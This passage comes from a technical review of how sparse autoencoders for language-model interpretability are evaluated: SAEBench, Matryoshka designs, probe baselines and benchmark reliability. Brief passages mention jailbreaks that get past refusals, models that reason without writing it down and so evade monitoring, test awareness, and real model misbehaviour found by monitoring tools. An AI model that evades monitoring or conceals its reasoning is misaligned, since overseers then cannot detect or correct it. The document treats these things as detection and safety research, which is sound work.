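An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary. With λ at 0.1, its loss is 0.20 for separate latents and 0.14 for absorption, so absorption has the lower loss. If training counts both the small and full dictionaries, separate latents have the lower total, at 1.30 compared with 2.14 for absorption. Absorption leaves the small dictionary with nothing to represent the parent, and the resulting error is much larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

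This works only if the parent's latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the child's. More than half of the latents in the Gemma SAEs belong only to the largest dictionary, and a parent and child both in that group could still merge. Choosing dictionary sizes at random for each training batch would reduce this risk, but Bussmann's team found that fixed sizes scored slightly better. The small dictionaries also make hedging worse.

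In a toy model with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only slight overlaps. Other SAEs were trained on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on words for girls and women, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on either name because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for the individual names and also a general one without gaps.

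On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE compared with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Someone choosing by reconstruction would pick the SAE with about ten times as much absorption. The choice is less clear when judged by the model's loss, because the two designs had about the same loss at higher L0. The nested training took about 50% longer.

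### Seven designs on the same tests

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. This makes the comparison much better controlled than one between SAEs from different papers.

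At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best sparsity-reconstruction frontier on Gemma, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and the original ReLU design. But in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. The SAEBench release page describes them as only "near best" on probing. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead. The ranking of other designs also varied between tests. For example, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption.

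Most of the remaining designs aimed to improve reconstruction, and the task metrics often could not distinguish between them. The weak form of Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, in which designs improve on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier but not on other measures. But some of the metrics may be too insensitive to detect a modest gain. Probing scores in particular fell within a narrow range for all designs, widths and sparsity levels.

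Matryoshka's advantage is too large to dismiss in this way, since Karvonen's team reported margins of 30 to 40% for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper share two authors, so support from other tests is useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same pattern in their synthetic data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts the SAEBench results but describes the problems as only partly solved.

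### The case for the frontier

The ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction, and it also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Work after 2023 to improve the sparsity-reconstruction frontier therefore also seems to have produced SAEs that do better on most of these tests. However, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best accuracy of all the SAEs when probing with one latent.

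The beta version's results on absorption reversed after Karvonen and colleagues improved their training of ReLU SAEs. In December 2024, they had reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which researchers had adopted for their better frontier, had much more absorption than ReLU SAEs. This suggested that optimizing one measure had worsened another. With the improved training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier ReLU SAEs had scored well because many of their latents never fired. Their conclusions about designs could therefore depend on how carefully they had trained the baseline.

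Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-reconstruction frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. The Matryoshka results support the claim that it is not sufficient well. Calling it necessary is reasonable as a warning against very poor reconstruction, but a design did not need to be near the top of the frontier to lead on the other tests.

### Width and sparsity

Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. For most designs it also increased absorption and lowered SCR, but Matryoshka SAEs improved on SCR and had only slightly more absorption. Wider Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with up to a million latents, also had better reconstruction and interpretability but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

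Gao's team found that wider SAEs did better on nearly every measure. Their explanation and ablation tests evaluated latents one at a time, so these tests would not have penalized an SAE for splitting a concept among many easily described latents. SCR removes a fixed number of latents, so it does penalize this splitting.

Removing a fixed number of latents also removes a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which could by itself explain the lower scores. Karvonen's team therefore repeated the test, removing from 5 to 500 latents. Most designs still got worse with width, although ReLU SAEs improved from a very low starting point. SAEs of all widths were trained on the same amount of data, so undertraining may account for some of the decline in the widest ones.

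No single L0 was best for every task. Lower values tended to make latents easier to interpret, while higher ones helped reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption. Probing and SCR scores were often best in between. TPP scores kept improving above an L0 of 400, which is surprising because scores on SCR, a very similar test, did not. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, but this does not explain why the two tests differ. They recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise anyone proposing a new design to test it at several values, since a design can look better just because its L0 suits the test.

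### A weaker pattern in a smaller model

On Pythia-160M, the designs compared on reconstruction much as they had on Gemma, but Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. The other tests that depend on labeled concepts also gave substantially different results. Karvonen's team think the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographics too weakly for the tests to work. This is plausible, since an SAE cannot separate concepts that its model barely represents. But the main comparison then rests mainly on one layer of one model, and according to the release page, Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or disappear in narrower SAEs.

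Karvonen and colleagues advise against ranking the designs by their average across the eight metrics, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and because users want different things from an SAE. For example, the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40 differ by 0.02 in variance explained and by 0.44 in absorption, so a plain average would reflect almost only the difference in absorption. Counting how many metrics each design wins would instead give the two differences equal weight. Neither method is based on what a user needs, and someone who wants to run the model on reconstructed activations may reasonably care more about the difference in variance explained.

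### What papers and releases report now

In August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still called it common practice to compare designs on a frontier plot. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the developers used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) begin their evaluation with the sparsity-reconstruction trade-off, then cover how often latents fire and how interpretable they are, but they do not report absorption or any other SAEBench task score. They write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open question.

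Papers that propose new designs now often report reconstruction and sparsity first, then results on other tasks. *SoftSAE* begins with the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, where its design is only competitive, and bases its case on absorption, SCR and TPP. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also starts with reconstruction and sparsity, followed by interpretability, probing and a case study on detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model).

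Some researchers now use SAEBench as a standard tool. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses it to compute all its SAE metrics, including L0 and squared error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered alongside six other scores. For a JumpReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, five times as much randomly chosen training data raised loss recovered from 0.945 to 0.961. Interpretability and TPP also rose, but SCR fell from 0.229 to 0.200, and absorption and probing got slightly worse. RAVEL stayed at 0.492, about what an edit that changed nothing would get. The changes are small and L0 also fell a little, so they may not mean much individually, but a paper that reported only reconstruction would have shown only an improvement.

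Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and recommended keeping four questions separate: whether an SAE recovers the right structure, whether people can understand its latents, whether the model uses them, and whether they help with a task. Applied papers do not always address all four. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studies spatial reasoning, and its table of SAE quality includes only squared error, variance explained and two measures of sparsity. One of its SAEs explains 99.96% of the variance. Some of its SAEs have 114,688 latents, while the training sets had at most about 420,000 tokens, or fewer than four per latent. With so little data, an SAE might reconstruct activations well by fitting particular examples, and none of the measures in the table would reveal this.

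*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, includes no frontier plot or SAEBench scores in its account of training and moves directly to applications. In one example, suppressing a single latent for Chinese text stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. Such examples are closer to what users want than any of SAEBench's eight metrics, but they don't show whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

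## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEBench and similar tests mostly compare SAEs with one another, so they can show which SAE is best but not whether any is worth using. An SAE could beat two hundred others at finding a latent for French text and still do worse than a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. Comparing an SAE with such a baseline requires knowing the right answers to the task, but not the model's true features.

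The baseline has an advantage because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. Researchers hoped that SAEs would make up for this by putting the information in a form that is easier to use. If a task depends on one concept and the SAE has a latent for it, a probe on that latent has much less to learn than a probe on thousands of raw activation values. It should therefore need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in them.

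### 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text.

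For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. As in k-sparse probing, they fitted a logistic regression to only the 16 or 128 most relevant latents. At each width they used the SAE with the highest L0, because higher L0 had given better probes. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

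With so many SAE probes available, a few would beat the baselines on the test data by luck. For each task, the researchers therefore picked the method with the best score on separate validation data, then recorded its test score. They did this first with only the baselines and then with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The score can fall because a method may get the best validation score by luck.

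The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, and tried four:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
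| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or altered, on eight tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

Validation scores would have been misleading in the last two conditions, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

One of the distribution-shift tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on text translated into French, because it never fired on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not include this limit.

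An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni's team did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared when the team looked harder for a strong baseline.

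### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also made some requests harmless without removing the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and alterations the probes had not seen.

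A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new kinds. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on several latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, since a probe with only a few latents should have had less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

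The SAEs' reconstruction error was part of the cause, because the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on new prompts. A linear probe trained on the Gemma Scope reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 below that of a probe trained on the raw activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on new ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell what else had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Alternatively, the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental patterns just as clearly. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from them. By looking at SAE latents, the team had noticed that only the harmless data contained questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training the probe.

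The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Their own result alone would not have persuaded them to do this, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, unlearning and steering. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat baselines. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

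### A poor guide or a poor tool?

When SAEs lose to linear probes, that is evidence that SAEs are a poor tool, but not that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is a poor guide to which SAE is best. People often conflate these two claims. Suppose three SAEs had probing scores of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, in the same order as their positions on the frontier, while logistic regression scored 0.95. The frontier would rank the SAEs perfectly, even though all three did worse than the baseline. It could also be useless for ranking a group of SAEs that all beat every baseline.

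Kantamneni's team tested the first claim separately by probing with eight SAE designs from SAEBench; the designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about. The results fit the weak form of Goodhart's law, but the variation in scores was much larger than the trend, so the test could have missed a modest real improvement.

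Smith and colleagues found another case in which the sparsity-reconstruction frontier was a doubtful measure of SAE quality. Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. The team largely removed them from JumpReLU SAEs by changing the sparsity penalty. This made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0, so the change would look worse on a frontier plot, but the remaining latents were at least as interpretable as before when weighted by how often each fired. The team advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the frontier and more on understanding why SAEs fail at tasks, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

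If the frontier is a poor guide to quality, the SAEs that lost to baselines may not have been the best that the method can produce. This defense of SAEs is reasonable, and two results support it. Further training on chat data partly succeeded, and SAEs with higher L0 did better in probing, which matters because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most public SAEs have too few active latents. However, none of the eight designs clearly improved probing, and Smith's team say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which can be fixed.

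Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage, because linear probes on raw activations already work so well. If probes on SAE latents do worse than these, that is a reason not to use the SAE for classification, but only weak evidence that its latents are wrong.

### Interpretability scores and steering

If the frontier is unreliable, one might rank SAEs by how interpretable their latents are. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues asked whether that ranking predicts how well SAEs can steer a model, which means changing what it writes by adding a latent's direction to its activations. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench, a benchmark on which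 simple prompting had already beaten SAEs.

For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents. A language model gave the resulting text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept in the latent's description, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

The researchers then compared every pair of SAEs and found a Kendall's τ of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Apart from ties, τ is the share of pairs that the interpretability and steering scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

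The test itself should produce some correlation, because an inaccurate description of a latent lowers both scores. The correlation also depended on sparsity. At an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54, but it was −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820, neither clearly different from zero. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. The interpretability score is therefore little help in choosing between two equally sparse SAEs.

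Choosing the right latents mattered more. Wang's team selected those that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, still far below the maximum of 2. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement was −0.069. That alone does not show interpretability is irrelevant, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. But the conference version, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026), also reports a near-zero correlation between interpretability and the steering score after selection.

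Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a true description of a unit can mislead because it isn't enough to predict what the unit does. Its example uses two units of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of later layers. Both units seemed to represent the color green, and both were active when the researchers asked a model for the color of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second unit mattered for color codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing this unit changed the answer to the code for blue.

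Averaging interpretability over latents can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE with a huge number of latents for specific word pairs and a small group of uninterpretable latents that do all the reconstruction. Its average interpretability would be excellent, so they recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires.

### Finding unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong job. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a chosen concept and wants to detect, add or remove it. Other methods do this well, but they are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has thought of, which SAEs do routinely.

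Their main example is generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers train an SAE on vectors that summarize whole headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model directly, topic models or word counts did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva led that earlier work, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. Researchers have also used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model, unsafe preferences in the human ratings used for training, and protein structures that predict stability at high temperatures.

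A latent can also be useful for discovery even if it misses some examples of its concept. If researchers notice from a latent for US cities that headlines about cities may get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. They could get the same idea from a latent that doesn't fire on New York. However, large gaps would weaken the latent's correlation with clicks, so the researchers might never select it.

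Kantamneni's team had tried two discovery tasks of this kind. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent led them to sentences with wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels checked. In a second dataset, a punctuation latent led them to discover that AI-written texts ended in a period more often than human ones. Logistic regression could find both problems too, so the team did not count either finding as a success for SAEs. But they had found both with SAEs first, and it is easier to show that a baseline can find a problem that is already known. Smith's team doubted that they would have noticed the missing questions in their data using only linear probes, unless they had read the data themselves.

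Peng and colleagues' distinction therefore fits the evidence fairly well, but they drew it after most of the results were known. The distinction is also not strict, since they mention some successes with known concepts, including unlearning in image generators. It gives little reason to use an SAE to someone who mainly wants to detect or prevent a specific behavior.

Anthropic uses SAEs for discovery in its safety work, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" for characterizing important safety behaviors. Its researchers start with transcripts of worrying behavior and look for active latents, such as those for distress or for a model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words.

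To reduce the number, they trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. A language model preferred this SAE's latents to an ordinary SAE's as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But it picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using this SAE's latents, compared with 95% using the ordinary SAE's. This again compares two kinds of SAE, so it does not show how either would do against a simpler method.

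### Neurons as a baseline

Researchers first trained SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Recent work questions that assumption. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) also found, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons were sparse and predictable, and could be described concisely.

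In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers should study the network directly instead of designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives. If it holds, new dictionaries will have to outperform a baseline that needs no training and has no reconstruction error.

### Where the large laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved further in the direction it announced in March 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a change from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The speaker in a related talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The company was still making SAEs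 for others to use, and released Gemma Scope 2 that same month.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly reason without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and the team has had to investigate real cases of misbehavior. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult.

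One newer tool still relies on reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Reconstruction can therefore be a useful training goal even if it is a poor way to rank SAEs. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

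## Do the task benchmarks measure quality?

Task scores are also proxies: a high score on sparse probing or SCR is meant to show that an SAE has found the model's features, but nobody can check this directly on a language model. In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the benchmark. The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a newer probing test added to SAEBench after its paper came out. The newer test uses the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni's team assembled, while the original probing test draws on only five datasets.

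### Scoring the same SAE five times

Many of these metrics involve randomness because they sample texts, train probes or pick latents at random. Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, but fixing the random seed only hides this variation. Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, so any difference between runs was noise.

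| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

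The last column applies when a researcher has run the metric once on each of two SAEs. If the SAEs were equally good, noise would produce a larger gap only 5% of the time. If one run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the cutoff is 2.78 of these standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96:

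$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes. The gap of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008, so it is no reason to prefer the second SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SCR fell by 0.029 with more training data. This is just under the SCR threshold of 0.031, so the drop may also be noise. The threshold is only a rule of thumb here, because the paper's SAE was for a different model and the noise can vary by about a factor of two between SAEs.

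A more basic problem with TPP is that the noise can be large relative to the scores. The SAEBench paper focuses on removing 20 latents, where the Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The minimum reliable difference is therefore about 0.063, so a second SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run to show that it was better.

### Comparing scores with known features

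A metric can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. An SAE's width, for example, never changes between evaluations and distinguishes SAEs perfectly, but it doesn't measure quality. To test validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven values of L0) on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data and built synthetic versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests. This method cannot check automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text.

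Chanin then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each score with MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Sparse probing correlated fairly well with MCC, between 0.48 and 0.87, on tasks involving features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart, because with 16 latents almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

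SCR and TPP depended heavily on how many latents the test removed:

| Latents removed | SCR's correlation with MCC | TPP's correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the audit's standard setting) | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

At the standard setting, TPP was essentially unrelated to quality. It tracked quality better (0.42) when the test concerned features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. Chanin suspects that TPP partly measures how much the latents mix learned features with unlearned ones.

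SCR looks acceptable at 10, but when Chanin scored a perfect SAE, whose latents had the true directions and activations, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Optimizing for SCR could therefore favor a worse SAE over one that had found the true features. On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

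### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Scores on both probing tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL overall improved during training. But when the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs, as if training were making them worse. SCR also fell at its standard setting for both BatchTopK SAEs.

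A score that falls during training does not prove that the metric is bad, because training can damage latents, as it did to a correct dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong*. For SCR with 500 latents removed, the synthetic data support Chanin's interpretation, since better SAEs also scored lower on those data. TPP at the same setting fell during training on a language model, but its correlation with MCC on synthetic data was 0.60. A correlation of that size is still a poor basis for choosing between SAEs, but it makes TPP's failure on the language model harder to explain.

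### Squared error separates SAEs most clearly

For each metric, Chanin divided the spread of the four SAEs' average scores by the typical noise from one training checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ by no more than the noise. The ratio was about 14 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

In a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished them. Four were squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity of the reconstruction and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. On nine of the 34 scores, a different version did best for each seed. Picking winners at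 random would produce this result on about 13 scores, so those nine give little reason to think any version was better.

This is awkward for critics of reconstruction, because the measure they wanted to replace is the most precise one available. Squared error is precise because it is an average over a huge number of activations and doesn't require training a probe or using a language model to judge the result.

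Squared error is precise, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of quality. It ranked the four Matryoshka versions in the same order for every seed, and the one with the fewest nested dictionaries came first. Nesting worsens an SAE's reconstruction somewhat, so this ranking was predictable and doesn't show which version has better latents. On synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but were among the worst at finding the features.

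The sae-probes test, which Chanin considers the most reliable, cannot detect damage to the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. This ruins the SAE for reconstructing activations or steering a model, but its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its interpretability score at 0.790, because both tests depend only on when latents fire. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero. Despite its faults, SCR can therefore detect damage that sae-probes misses. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL will be the only task metric in the audit that depends on the decoder, so SCR and TPP need replacements.

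### Which SAEBench conclusions weaken

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. Without these two scores, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, where their lead over BatchTopK SAEs is large. The audit did not test the absorption metric, though, because that metric detects one particular fault.

Noise is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR. Karvonen's team reported margins of 30 to 40%, while the minimum reliable difference with 20 latents removed is about 12% of the Gemma Scope SAE's score. SCR also still correlated positively with known quality at that setting. It is still unclear whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

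SAEBench's conclusions about width and sparsity lose more support. The evidence that wider SAEs separate concepts less well came largely from SCR and TPP, and TPP was the score that kept improving above an L0 of 400. An earlier experiment had also raised doubts about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, and these did worse than SAEs for the trained model on most metrics, but not on TPP. The researchers suggested that the TPP comparison was misleading because probes on the random model were already inaccurate.

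The finding that ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL scores still stands. But the audit confirms that most of the metrics are insensitive, so the similar scores of the other designs are weaker evidence that better reconstruction didn't help.

Results from synthetic data give mixed independent support for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports nearly the reverse on the same synthetic data. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.31 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.64 for TopK. The two studies trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently, so the ranking may depend on those choices.

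### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which Korznikov and colleagues released in February 2026, tests the metrics in another way. If a score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions. One kept its random initial decoder directions, and another kept its random initial encoder directions. In the third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the results were:

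| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE also scored barely higher on automated interpretability (0.90) than the version with a nearly random decoder (0.88). This fits earlier evidence that automated methods can produce plausible descriptions even for SAEs trained on language models with random weights (mentioned in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

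No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric, so the paper's conclusion that its baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. It rests on taking the best baseline for each metric. Across several models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per version, some real differences may not have reached significance in the remaining comparisons. Still, the probing gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the one with a random decoder is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035, so someone who ran the test once on each SAE could not reliably tell them apart.

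Some of the close scores are also less surprising because the SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, and probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire. The SAE with a random encoder is a better test of these two metrics. It did worse on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

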